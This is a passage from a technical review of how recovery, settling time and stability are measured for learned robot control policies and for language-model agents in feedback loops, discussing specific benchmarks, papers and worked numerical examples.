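### Imposing the same failure on every policy

Two other preprints avoid most of this bias by causing the failure deliberately. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called LIBERO-Recovery for simulated tasks with five or six steps. At a randomly chosen boundary between steps, the simulator either shifts an object by up to 5 centimetres along each axis or switches the gripper between open and closed. The recovery rate is the share of these runs in which the robot completes the whole task.

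OpenVLA, an earlier vision-language-action model, recovered in 12.3 per cent of runs. HELM adds three parts to OpenVLA: a memory of earlier images, a network that predicts whether the next action will fail, and a controller that returns the robot to an earlier state and tries again. HELM recovered in 54.2 per cent of runs, and a version that continued from the disturbed state instead of going back recovered in 38.7 per cent. Going back is only possible if the robot can reverse what it has done, which it can't do after spilling a drink. Zeng and colleagues recommend the version that doesn't go back for real robots.

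These rates also reflect failures that the disturbance didn't cause. Without any disturbance, OpenVLA completed 58.4 per cent of the tasks and HELM 81.5 per cent. Under disturbance, OpenVLA kept about 21 per cent of its undisturbed success rate and HELM about 67 per cent, so most of HELM's advantage comes from how it handles the disturbance. The protocol leaves one source of bias, because a policy has to reach the chosen boundary before the simulator can disturb it, and Zeng and colleagues don't describe what happens to runs that fail earlier.

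*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRBench, a benchmark that divides each run into a normal phase, an error phase and a recovery phase. It scores recovery only after confirming that the robot is in a failed state, so a policy can't raise its recovery score by reaching the object more reliably. In simulation, the researchers make the grasp fail by holding the gripper open for about a second when it should be closing.

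On ten tasks for two-armed robots, π0.5 recovered in 15.0 per cent of runs and the RePO-VLA policy in 37.0 per cent. Two tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, accounted for 81 per cent of π0.5's successes. Its success rates on them were 64 and 58 per cent with the error, about as good as the 52 and 60 per cent without it, probably because neither task depends on closing the gripper at that moment. On the other eight tasks, π0.5 recovered in 3.5 per cent of runs and RePO-VLA in 25 per cent. The check for a failed state evidently accepted some runs in which nothing important had gone wrong, which inflated π0.5's overall recovery rate.

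#### Dose-response tests

Both protocols report one number for disturbances of a fixed size or range. A dose-response test repeats the run at several sizes and plots success against size, as push tests on legged robots do with force. For LIBERO-Recovery, an experimenter could shift the object by 1, 2, 4 and 8 centimetres. A policy that ignores the object's position, like A, would succeed until the shift exceeded the gripper's reach and then fail every time. If the policy followed the object, its success rate would fall much more slowly.

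The same test suits a compressed policy, one that engineers have shrunk to run on a smaller computer. The original and compressed policies may succeed equally often without a disturbance and differ only when the disturbance is large, so comparing them without disturbances could miss a loss of robustness from compression. A useful summary is the disturbance size at which each policy's success rate falls to half its undisturbed value. Using the same starting scenes and disturbance directions for both policies removes differences due to chance in the disturbances.

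### Training on recoveries

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. Recordings of failures and their corrections supply more, but a policy that copies a whole recording also learns the mistake at its beginning. When Liufu and colleagues added whole recordings to the training data for folding a towel, the success rate without disturbances fell from 40 per cent to zero.

Training therefore has two stages. The first uses only the corrections, each as a separate demonstration that starts in the failed state. The second uses the whole recordings and labels each moment with a value between zero and one, low for actions that led to the failure and high for the correction. The policy learns to associate actions with these values. In use, it always receives the highest value, so it needs no separate system to detect failures.

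When a person interfered with towel folding, the policy trained on the full data without values succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, and the one trained with values succeeded in 70 per cent. The main real-world tests used ten trials per task, and if this comparison did too, the difference is between two successes and seven. The headline rise from 20 to 75 per cent under interference covers only towel folding and pouring water, and was measured after the researchers had quadrupled the recovery data. With the original amount of data, the full method succeeded in 30 per cent of trials across four tasks, and the first stage alone in 37.5 per cent. The values seem to help only when there are enough recorded recoveries to learn from.

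*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with changes to the scene and 800 ordinary ones. The demonstrations with changes left out the test tasks, but the ordinary ones covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the test tasks. Average success on five kinds of change rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent. More than two-thirds of that gain came from obstacles, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent, which also confirms that there was a way round the obstacle. For a moved target, success rose only from 61.9 to 68.8 per cent. No control group was trained on ordinary demonstrations alone, so a gain of that size could come from the extra practice on the test tasks. The tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show whether π0.5 would cope better with a new kind.

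## Policies that never settle

Settling time has no clear meaning in many manipulation tasks, because they have no fixed target. But even a policy with a fixed target, such as one that holds a drone at a point, can work well without having a settling time. Its error may level off outside the tolerance band, its own actions may keep the machine moving, or noise may keep pushing the machine out of the band.

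### Errors that level off

Suppose a policy reduces an error x at a rate a while a disturbance d pushes against it:

ẋ = −ax + d, with |d| ≤ D

After a start at x₀, the error obeys

|x(t)| ≤ |x₀|e^(−at) + (D/a)(1 − e^(−at))

and this guaranteed bound tends to D/a. With a = 2 per second and D = 0.1, that is 0.05. A constant disturbance of 0.1 therefore keeps the error outside a band of 0.02 around the target for ever. With the band centred on the final value, the settling time is still about two seconds.

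The engineer can instead report an ultimate bound, a level that the error eventually falls below and stays below, along with the time this takes. If this system starts at x₀ = 1, its error stays below 0.06 after 2.3 seconds under any disturbance within the limit. Lyapunov certificates that allow for model error prove bounds of this kind.

A test with a short hold can wrongly count a policy as settled when the disturbance varies slowly. If d = 0.1 sin 2t, the error swings between −0.035 and 0.035 forever, but it spends 0.6 seconds inside the 0.02 band each time it crosses zero. A criterion that requires the error to stay in the band for half a second would therefore be met.

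A neural policy can cause a residual error without any outside disturbance. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, point out that the goal may not be an equilibrium, because the network only approximates the command that would hold the machine there. If the command is wrong by 0.1 at the target in the system above, the error is again 0.05. They correct this by subtracting the network's output at the goal:

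u(x) = u_g − K(x − x_g) + N(x) − N(x_g)

Here x_g is the goal, u_g the command that holds the machine there, K the gains of a linear-quadratic regulator and N the network. A final function keeps the result within the motor's limits. At the goal, all terms except u_g cancel. The method requires the correct u_g, so a steady wind or an inaccurate model still leaves an error.

The reward can also leave a steady-state error. A quadratic penalty falls by 0.19 when the error shrinks from 1 to 0.9, but by only 0.01 when it shrinks from 0.1 to zero, so removing the last tenth improves the reward very little. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier research that found notable steady-state errors with such rewards.

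*Leveling the Playing Field* used a position reward proportional to exp(−|e|/δ), where e is the position error, and lowered δ from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. Closing the last five centimetres therefore adds 6 per cent of the full position reward at the start of training and 39 per cent at the end. The learned controller still kept a slight offset when it followed a moving target, while the geometric controller's error converged to zero. But over 1,000 simulated quadrotor runs, the learned controller had the lower root-mean-square position error, 0.119 metres against 0.158, because it removed the large initial error faster. The offset would make up more of the learned controller's error in longer runs.

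For some tasks the offset hardly matters. When a simulated drone with an arm had 0.79 seconds to catch a ball, the learned controller succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts and the geometric one in 30 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller succeeded in 99 per cent and the geometric one in 97 per cent.

### Integral action

The classical remedy for a constant offset is integral action. The controller adds up the error over time, η = ∫x dt, and subtracts kη from its command:

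ẋ = −ax − kη + d

The system can come to rest only when η stops changing, which requires x to be zero. At that point η equals d/k, so kη cancels the disturbance. With k = 1, the constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes the error up to 0.037, and after 2.5 seconds the error stays within the 0.02 band. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) uses the same addition to give a linear-quadratic regulator zero steady-state error after a step change in its target.

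Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, built an integrator into an actor-critic policy by doubling the number of outputs. One output of each pair goes directly to the machine, and the other feeds a running sum that the controller adds to the first. They trained 550 policies with the sum and 550 without it to hold a simulated power grid's voltage steady, then compared the best policy from each group under 20 constant loads. The comparison left out the first 100 of the 500 steps at each load, so it covers only the steady state.

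The running sum lowered the error score by 48 per cent, from 0.0528 to 0.0273. A classical controller with integral action scored 0.0276. The score is an average of the square root of the voltage error relative to a limit, so if the error was about the same at every step, the voltage error itself fell by 73 per cent, from 0.28 to 0.07 per cent of the limit.

However, training became less reliable, and some policies with the running sum performed very badly. On another task, controlling the current in an electric motor, the median policy with the sum was slightly worse than the median policy without it, but Weber and colleagues had tuned the training settings only for the power grid.

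Integral action that works in simulation may also fail on the real machine. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a policy that learned to use an integrator against disturbances in the simulator but kept a steady-state error in flight. Changing the integrator, the reward and the training disturbances reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers then fully compensated for the error by estimating it and adding the estimate to the target angle. This correction acts outside the fast control loop, because integral action inside the loop would have reduced the stability margin.

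#### A settling time that hides the improvement

The preprint by Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, shows how much depends on how settling is defined. They trained a policy to control the height of the plasma in a simulation based on one recorded discharge of the tokamak, and tested it in a simulation based on another. The target height rose by 50 millimetres, held steady and returned to zero within 250 milliseconds. The settling time was the first moment, from 10 milliseconds onwards, after which the error stayed within 5 millimetres for at least 20 milliseconds.

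They also reported the time-weighted error ∫ t|e| dt, which gives late errors more weight. The last column of the table gives the constant error that would produce the same total over the run.

| Controller | Settling time | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m s²) | Equivalent constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 2.1 mm |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | Never | 96.07 | 30.7 mm |
| Linear-quadratic regulator with integral action | 79 ms | 9.20 | 2.9 mm |
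| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 4.5 mm |
| Learned policy with integral action | 19 ms | 3.06 | 1.0 mm |

Integral action lengthened the learned policy's settling time but cut its time-weighted error by 78 per cent. The settling times are a poor guide here because the rule allows no value below 10 milliseconds and requires the plasma to stay within the band for less than a tenth of the run. Without integral action, the policy's equivalent error was close to the edge of the band, so the plasma could have drifted out later without affecting the settling time.

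On the real tokamak, Xing and colleagues compared the policy with the existing PID controller over adjacent 100-millisecond periods in seven discharges. Both typically had an average error of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the policy used less voltage every time. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current ramped down, and the plasma then drifted and oscillated more widely. Classical controllers can also fail to settle; in some plasma configurations, the PID controller commonly leaves an oscillation of about five centimetres.

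### Actions that keep switching

Some policies keep the machine moving by switching rapidly between extreme actions. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why reward maximisation can favour this. Suppose the action a can take any value from −1 to 1 and affects the motion linearly. Let σ be the future reward gained per unit of action at this moment, and c(a) the cost of acting. The best action maximises

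σa − c(a)

If there is no penalty for acting, the best action is 1 whenever σ is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, however small σ is. When σ = 0.2, the best action is zero with a penalty of |a| and 0.1 with a penalty of a². Of the three cases, only the quadratic penalty makes the best action grow gradually with the size of σ.

Control engineers call switching between extremes bang-bang control, and for some problems, such as reaching a target in the shortest time, it is provably optimal. At the target itself σ is zero, so this argument doesn't determine the action. A policy that uses only extremes then has to switch back and forth to stay there, which engineers call chatter. For example, let each action move the error by a tenth of its value:

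xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1aₜ

A policy that always pushes towards zero at full strength can move the error from 0.05 to −0.05 and back indefinitely, so the error never comes within 0.02 of the target. If the policy acts ten times as often and each action moves the error a tenth as far, the error ends up within 0.01 of the target and has a settling time. But the motor now reverses ten times as often, and a record of the error alone would show the improvement without the extra wear.

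Seyde and colleagues tested how much a policy loses by using only extreme actions. They replaced the continuous range of actions with a choice between its two limits. They did this with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including walking and running. The restricted policies generally performed as well as the ordinary ones, which also chose extreme actions most of the time on several tasks.

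The cart-and-pole task turned out differently because its reward penalizes acting. The ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and then almost no action to balance it. The restricted policy also balanced the pole, but it kept making full-strength pushes and incurring the penalty. Penalizing action therefore reduces chatter, though Seyde and colleagues also found that it can make ordinary policies explore less during training and so miss good solutions.

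A smoothness penalty charges for changes in the action instead:

−w|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|²

With a smoothness penalty of weight w, switching between −1 and 1 adds a penalty of 4w at every step, or 200w per second for a policy that acts 50 times a second. A single change from 0 to 1 in response to a push adds w once, and holding the action at 1 against a steady wind then adds nothing. A penalty on the action's size would penalize that steady effort as well. However, a large w also discourages the fast reactions needed to recover from a hard push.

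Smoothness penalties are common in drone control, but there is little direct evidence of how they affect settling. The closest measurement is in *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026), a preprint about a drone with tilting rotors. When the researchers removed a reward for reaching the target pose, the steady-state errors in position and orientation hardly changed, but the actions changed faster and the rotor joints followed their commands less accurately. They conclude that this reward mainly suppresses leftover oscillation near the target. This is only indirect evidence about smoothness penalties, because the removed reward was not one. But it does confirm that a drone's actions can become much less smooth with almost no change in its pose error, so experimenters should report the rate of change of the actions alongside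 the error.

### Noise that never stops

Sensor noise and gusts can push a machine out of its band at any time. Suppose the error follows

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ

where w is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the long run the error has a standard deviation of 0.023 and lies outside a band of 0.05 at 2.9 per cent of steps. The strict settling time is infinite because another exit always comes eventually. There is no ultimate bound either, since normal noise has no largest value, and the largest error in a test tends to grow with the length of the test.

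The long-run distribution of the error still describes this system well. The error is within 0.045 at 95 per cent of steps and within 0.059 at 99 per cent. An experimenter can estimate these figures by recording a long run and discarding the initial transient. Successive errors resemble each other, so the run has to be longer than it would if they were independent. In this example, 1,000 steps determine the average error only as precisely as 53 independent measurements would.

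The tilt-rotor preprint reports the distribution of errors across 1,000 target poses, with each error averaged over the last half second before the simulated drone received its next target. The learned policy's orientation errors were more tightly distributed than those of a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with equations of motion, but its position errors were larger. Some of the controller's orientation errors arose because it drove the rotor joints to their limits and could not correct the remaining error. An average over all targets would have hidden these cases. But half a second is too short to show slow drift or rare large errors, so the distribution describes differences between targets more than variation over time.

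#### Walkers that eventually fall

If noise has no upper limit, a walking robot will eventually meet a disturbance that it can't survive. Byl and Tedrake (2009) studied this problem in *Metastable Walking Machines*, using simple walkers on randomly uneven ground. If every step carries at least some fixed chance of a fall, the probability of walking for ever is zero. A yes-or-no test of stability therefore can't distinguish a robot that walks for hours from one that falls within seconds. Byl and Tedrake used the physics term "metastable" for walking that lasts a long time but eventually fails, and measured it by the mean time to failure.

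Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step. It takes 10,000 steps on average before it falls, or about 83 minutes at two steps per second. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99 per cent, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Half of such robots fall within about 6,900 steps, which is below the average because a few very long walks raise it.

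Such a robot would almost always pass a 100-step test, so the test is a weak measure. Dividing the total steps from many runs by the number of falls gives a better estimate of the mean number of steps between falls. With 20 falls in 200,000 steps, the estimate is 10,000 steps, with a standard error of about 22 per cent. If the robot never falls, the rule of three gives a lower limit on the mean. About 30,000 steps without a fall, or just over four hours of walking, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the mean is at least 10,000.

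Noise also changes what it means to recover from a push. Suppose a robot that is walking steadily has a 1 per cent chance of stumbling at each step. On the step after a stumble, it has a 49.5 per cent chance of being steady again, a 50 per cent chance of still stumbling and a 0.5 per cent chance of falling. On average, it takes about 10,200 steps to fall if it starts steady and 10,100 if it starts in a stumble, so its starting state has little effect on how long it stays up.

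The robots still upright soon reach a fixed mixture, with about 2 per cent of them stumbling at any moment. The effect of the starting state on this mixture shrinks by about half at each step and is below 2 per cent of its original size after six steps. Byl and Tedrake's analysis derives both the time to fall and the time to settle from the eigenvalues of the matrix of probabilities of moving between states. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the fallen state. The second, here 0.9999, gives the rate of falling, and the third, here 0.49, gives the rate at which the effect of the starting state fades.

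An experimenter can define a noisy walker as recovered from a push when the pushed robots that remain upright have the same distribution of tilt and speed as unpushed robots. The experimenter still has to count falls separately.

#### A settling time that measures failure

*Learning Metastable Dynamics* (Majumdar, Salamati and colleagues, 2026) uses "settling time" in a different sense. It presents a learned model of how queues build up at computer servers, with no learned controller. When a server responds late, its clients resend their requests, and the extra load can keep the server overloaded long after the original problem has passed. A neural network converts the queue length and delay into 20 numbers that evolve by a fixed matrix, which makes the system's slow behaviour easy to calculate.

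The paper defines the settling time as

T = sup over x₀ of min{ t : ‖xₜ − x_∞‖ < δ }

where xₜ is the average state over many runs and x_∞ its final value. This is the time of first entry into the band from the worst starting state, with no requirement to stay. The paper's upper limit on T is stricter than the definition. It comes from a bound on the error in the matrix model that shrinks at every step, so once the bound is inside the band, the model's error can't leave again.

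The definition also measures the approach to the final state, not to the metastable one, and a long settling time is a warning sign of metastability. For the walking robot, the final state is lying on the floor. The share of robots still upright takes about 40,000 steps to drop below 2 per cent. That would be the settling time for a 2 per cent band, and it would be shorter if the robots fell sooner.

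Short recordings can reveal metastability but may give a wrong estimate of how long it lasts. With recordings of 10,000 time steps, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix was 0.9973, which corresponds to a decay time of about 370 steps. With recordings of 1,000 steps, it was 0.9947. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that this is still close to one, but if the model's time step was the same, the decay time falls to about 190 steps.

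### What the policy remembers

A policy with memory has to settle along with the machine. Its action depends on stored numbers h as well as on the current observation o:

uₜ = π(hₜ, oₜ), hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, oₜ)

The state of the closed loop is then the pair (x, h), and the loop is at rest only when both parts are.

The integrator from earlier in this section is the simplest case. After a long steady wind, the error x is zero and the stored sum η is 0.1. If the wind suddenly stops, the machine is on target and not moving at that moment, but the controller still applies the force that had balanced the wind. This pushes the error to −0.037 before it returns to zero. Someone who checked only x when the wind stopped would have recorded a full recovery.

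Neural policies can store far more. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent policy, which passes internal numbers from each step to the next, for a small quadrotor. Twelve numbers describe the motion of the drone's body, but the policy has two layers of 64 units and receives the last 32 observations, each at least 22 numbers long. Another recurrent network estimates outside forces from the last 64 observations, and the controller averages the last 32 estimates. If this network also runs 50 times a second, a gust can affect the policy for 1.9 seconds after it ends, even if the drone is already back at its target.

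No one appears to have published an experiment that displaces the hidden state of a learned robot policy and measures how long it takes to return. The test would be straightforward in a simulator. The experimenter pushes the robot, waits until its body is back in its tolerance band, and then makes two copies of the simulation. One copy keeps the policy's hidden state, and the other receives the hidden state from an unpushed run at the same body state. Both then continue with the same random noise. If they diverge, the policy had not yet recovered when the body had.

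An experimenter can't copy the state of a physical robot's body exactly, but can push the robot twice and vary the delay between the body's return to its band and the second push. If the robot falls more often after short delays than after long ones, something is still displaced when the body re-enters its band. That could be the policy's memory or a part of the body that the recovery criterion doesn't measure, such as a joint that is still moving.

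## Language models inside feedback loops

A large language model generates text from the text it has received so far. In a physical feedback loop, it can choose targets or settings for an ordinary controller, which then moves a machine. It can also work as a software agent that calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and chooses its next call. Control theory fits the physical loop much better because the machine still has a state that engineers can measure in numbers.

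### Choosing targets for a controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey, describe a loop that runs at two speeds. A language model takes seconds or minutes to answer, which is too slow to keep a machine stable. A fast controller κ does that, and the language model supplies its parameters θ at times t₁, t₂ and so on:

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

The parameters can be a target, a safety limit, a gain or a choice of mode, and they stay fixed until the language model's next answer arrives. The answers come at uneven intervals, so engineers can analyse them with the established theory of irregular sampling. A failed call is like a lost sensor reading, and the controller keeps the old parameters.

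Old parameters cause errors even if the language model makes no mistakes. Suppose the model tells a drone where to find a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second. Each answer takes two seconds to compute, and answers arrive five seconds apart. Just before a new answer arrives, the drone is using a position that is seven seconds old and 1.4 metres behind the vehicle. If one call fails, the gap grows to 2.4 metres.

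Du and Chan treat the language model's mistakes as a disturbance. They write the parameters as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the right choice and δ the error. If the command changes by at most L times any change in θ, the error disturbs it by at most L|δ|. If the loop with the right parameters is also input-to-state stable, then

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(L sup|δ|)

The β term fades with time, so the state ends up within a distance set by the language model's largest error. Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own assumptions.

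A language model might set the target height r for a drone whose controller changes its height z according to ż = −a(z − r). If r is always within D of the right height, the drone ends up within D of it. Raising the gain a gets it there sooner and reduces the effect of a steady wind, but it doesn't reduce D, because the controller follows a wrong target as closely as a right one.

The template is weaker when the language model sets gains. In the pole's control law, an error in k₁ changes the command by that error times the lean, so no fixed L covers every lean. The template also assumes a stable loop, and k₁ must exceed 1 to hold the pole up, so a language model that writes 0.9 instead of 9 violates that assumption.

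### Does the error have a bound?

Du and Chan state their limit on δ as a known upper bound on the probability that |δ| exceeds a given size. Even a small probability adds up over many calls, as it does over a walking robot's steps. If one call in 1,000 exceeds that size and the language model answers every ten seconds, the chance that at least one call exceeds it in an hour is 30 per cent, assuming the calls are independent.

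Nobody appears to have measured such a limit for a language model in a control loop. In their abstract, Du and Chan describe hallucinations (confident but unfounded outputs) as bounded disturbances, but they later write that the error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". A language model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so its output probabilities don't reveal the true error rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets a planner defer decisions when uncertain, can limit how often the planner is wrong but not how large its errors are. Du and Chan also found no benchmark that scores closed-loop stability under language-model errors. They don't claim to cover all the research, so a measurement may exist.

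A plausible but wrong command can exceed the assumed limit without making the machine unstable. If the right height is 1.2 metres and the language model writes 12, the drone climbs smoothly towards 12 metres and may hit the ceiling on the way. In an empty field, its settling time would look normal if the tolerance band were centred on 12 metres. In a nonlinear loop, a large error can also push the state out of the basin of attraction. In the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³ + d, if x starts at zero, it stays bounded for a constant d of up to 0.385 but grows without limit at 0.4.

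Engineers can impose a limit instead of measuring one. If the controller accepts only heights between 0.5 and 3 metres, and the right height is in that range, the error can't exceed 2.5 metres. A control barrier function is a more precise filter, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the machine in a safe set. For a drone under a three-metre ceiling, it could limit the climbing speed to

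ż ≤ α(3 − z)

with α a positive constant, so that the permitted speed falls to zero at the ceiling. The filter prevents only the collisions that the engineer has described to it. A wrong target of 2.5 metres would pass through unchanged.

### Stability and control lag in software agents

A software agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, checks the results and decides when to retry or stop. In a position paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat the harness as the controller. They call a run stable if expected progress towards the goal never reverses:

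E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ ] ≤ V(sₜ), with V(s) = d(s, Ω)

Here s is the agent's state (the text in its context and any stored memory), Ω is the set of states consistent with the goal, and d is a distance.

This condition resembles the one for a Lyapunov function but doesn't imply convergence, because V can stay constant, as it does when an agent repeats a useless command forever. If d is never negative, the condition does limit the probability that V ever reaches a level c to V(s₀)/c. An agent that starts at a distance of 2 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

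To use this result, an experimenter must choose a distance d for each task, because Zhang and colleagues do not specify one. If d is the number of failing tests, an agent that deliberately breaks ten tests while reorganising a program counts as unstable, even if every test passes at the end.

They define control lag as the number of steps from the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed tool call, to a corrective signal reaching the model. If an agent edits the wrong file at step 10, the harness detects the problem at step 40, and the model receives a message at step 41, the control lag is one step, even though the error had 31 steps to spread. A control engineer would also count the time before detection. An undetected error has no control lag, and the measure stops when the signal arrives, whether or not the agent then recovers.

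Detecting an error can take longer than correcting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. *PIVOT* (2026) restarted failed runs from successively later steps to find the last step from which a restart could still satisfy the constraint that the original run violated. This step was in the middle of the run in 14 of 20 cases, the first step in four and the last in two.

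Zhang and colleagues ran three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each, and measured only success rates. The most elaborate harness, which checked each step and could return to earlier checkpoints, succeeded 8.5 to 13 percentage points more often than the simplest. With the same harness, changing the model shifted the rate by only 2.5 to 5 points. Better feedback may explain part of the gain, but the harnesses also differed in the text and tools they gave the model. The researchers did not estimate stability, drift or control lag in these runs and have not yet run the perturbation test they propose.

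### No agreed distance between texts

A pole's distance from upright is the difference between two angles, but text has no equivalent measure. "Delete the old files" and "Don't delete the old files" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, while two programs that do the same job may have hardly a line in common. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the number of failing tests or another model's judgement. In *Sentry* (2026), a language model judges that an agent has recovered if the agent has stopped the diagnosed behaviour and resumed valid progress. This judgement can mark the time of recovery, but it doesn't measure how large the error was or how fast it shrank.

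An agent's context also grows at every step, so its full state never recurs and it has no equilibrium or limit cycle in the strict sense. An experimenter could track only the agent's files, which can return exactly to an earlier version, but the agent's next action also depends on its context.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, presented the same tool errors to 13 open models in different ways. When the error was temporary and appeared in the usual place, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When an error can't be fixed, the right response is to stop and tell the user. Llama models had severe trouble stopping when the researchers replaced the failed call with a note about it, but not when they kept the failed call and added the note in a new message. The external system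 was in the same condition either way, so the conversation has to count as part of the agent's state, just as a recurrent policy's memory does.

### Drift in conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used another model's predictions to define a distance. At each turn t, they compared the test model's probabilities for the next piece of text, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p:

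Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) ln( qₜ(y)/pₜ(y) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Both models received the same conversation, and GPT-4.1 also received the original goal.

In one experiment, the test model spent eight turns rewriting a passage as three bullet points of 100 to 200 words in an academic tone, while the user pressed for a more conversational style. The researchers repeated the original instructions at turns 3 and 6. In a second experiment, the test model played a customer of a shop or an airline, with reminders of its goal at turns 4 and 7.

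The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminders lowered its measured average by 6 to 12 per cent, for example from 5.83 to 5.39 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. However, another table in the paper lists a divergence of only 0.42 for that model without reminders, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

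Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

and interpreted a negative slope b as a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium at −a/b. The size of the values suggests that these fits come from the rewriting task.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
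| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |

A negative slope can arise without any such force. If the divergence at each turn varied randomly and independently around a fixed average, the expected slope would be −1 and R², the share of variation that the line explains, would be 0.5. The 70B model's slope and R² without reminders almost exactly match these values, so its divergence at one turn may be unrelated to its divergence at the turn before.

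With reminders, the equilibrium fitted for the 8B model is unstable. Each turn multiplies a deviation from the equilibrium, −a/b, by 1 + b. Here that factor is −1.44, so the deviation would change sign and grow by 44 per cent every turn. Noise probably explains this result, since eight turns provide only seven changes to fit. Reminders also raised the 70B model's estimated equilibrium, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

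The rewriting task doesn't test recovery either, because the conflicting instructions become stronger and never stop. To test it, an experimenter could insert one conflicting instruction, withdraw it, and compare the following turns with those of an undisturbed conversation. One sample conversation in the paper shows something closer to recovery. With a limit of 130 words, the 8B model wrote 170, then 160, then 125 after a reminder, so it needed an outside correction. Word count is a clear measure of distance with an obvious tolerance band, but it covers only one part of the task.

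### Errors in the middle of a task

In the preprint *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected a single error into household tasks that an agent using Qwen3-14B performed in a text simulator. About a quarter of the way through, they replaced one observation with the observation from two actions earlier and left the simulated house unchanged. This lowered the success rate on 75 test tasks from 81.3 to 60.0 per cent. Removing the observation's content lowered it only to 72.0 per cent, so outdated information did more harm than missing information.

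They then tested delayed corrections, the closest measured counterpart to control lag, counting the delay from the error. They split each run into two identical copies. One continued as before, while the other took an extra "look" action that returned the current observation. On 93 tasks that the agent could complete without disturbance, an immediate look raised success by 7.5 points after an outdated observation but lowered it by 6.5 points when nothing was wrong. The difference between these effects was 14.0 points with no delay and 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points after one, two and four actions. Waiting up to four actions did not clearly make the correction less useful, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 25 points for the no-delay difference.

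Looking may have helped mainly by adding a step to the run, rather than by giving the agent correct information. In a further test with a delay of four actions, the extra look rescued ten tasks, and eight of them also succeeded when Xiao and colleagues hid the observation it returned. The agent always chose the most probable text, so any added step could have changed its later actions, sometimes for the better. That would also explain why an unnecessary look could make an otherwise successful run fail.

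In the preprint *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps agents took to recover from their own errors. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The longest took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

These medians leave out every error without a recovery. Agents recovered from 54.8 per cent of desktop errors, so the median over all desktop errors would lie near the 91st percentile of the recovery times (0.5/0.548). They recovered from 32.8 per cent of web errors, which is less than half, so the median over all web errors is undefined. Timing also stopped when the run first met a criterion written for that error, and a relapse counted as a new error, so the figures are recovery times rather than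 settling times. Relapses and other unresolved errors matter because agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent when they recovered from some and 20.6 per cent when they recovered from none.

On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 per cent of its errors and the one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 per cent. This is evidence against the view, argued by Zhang and colleagues, that an agent's response to errors depends on the harness and does not improve with a better model. The comparison isn't conclusive, since each agent made its own errors and the harnesses may have differed.

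### Actions that can't be undone

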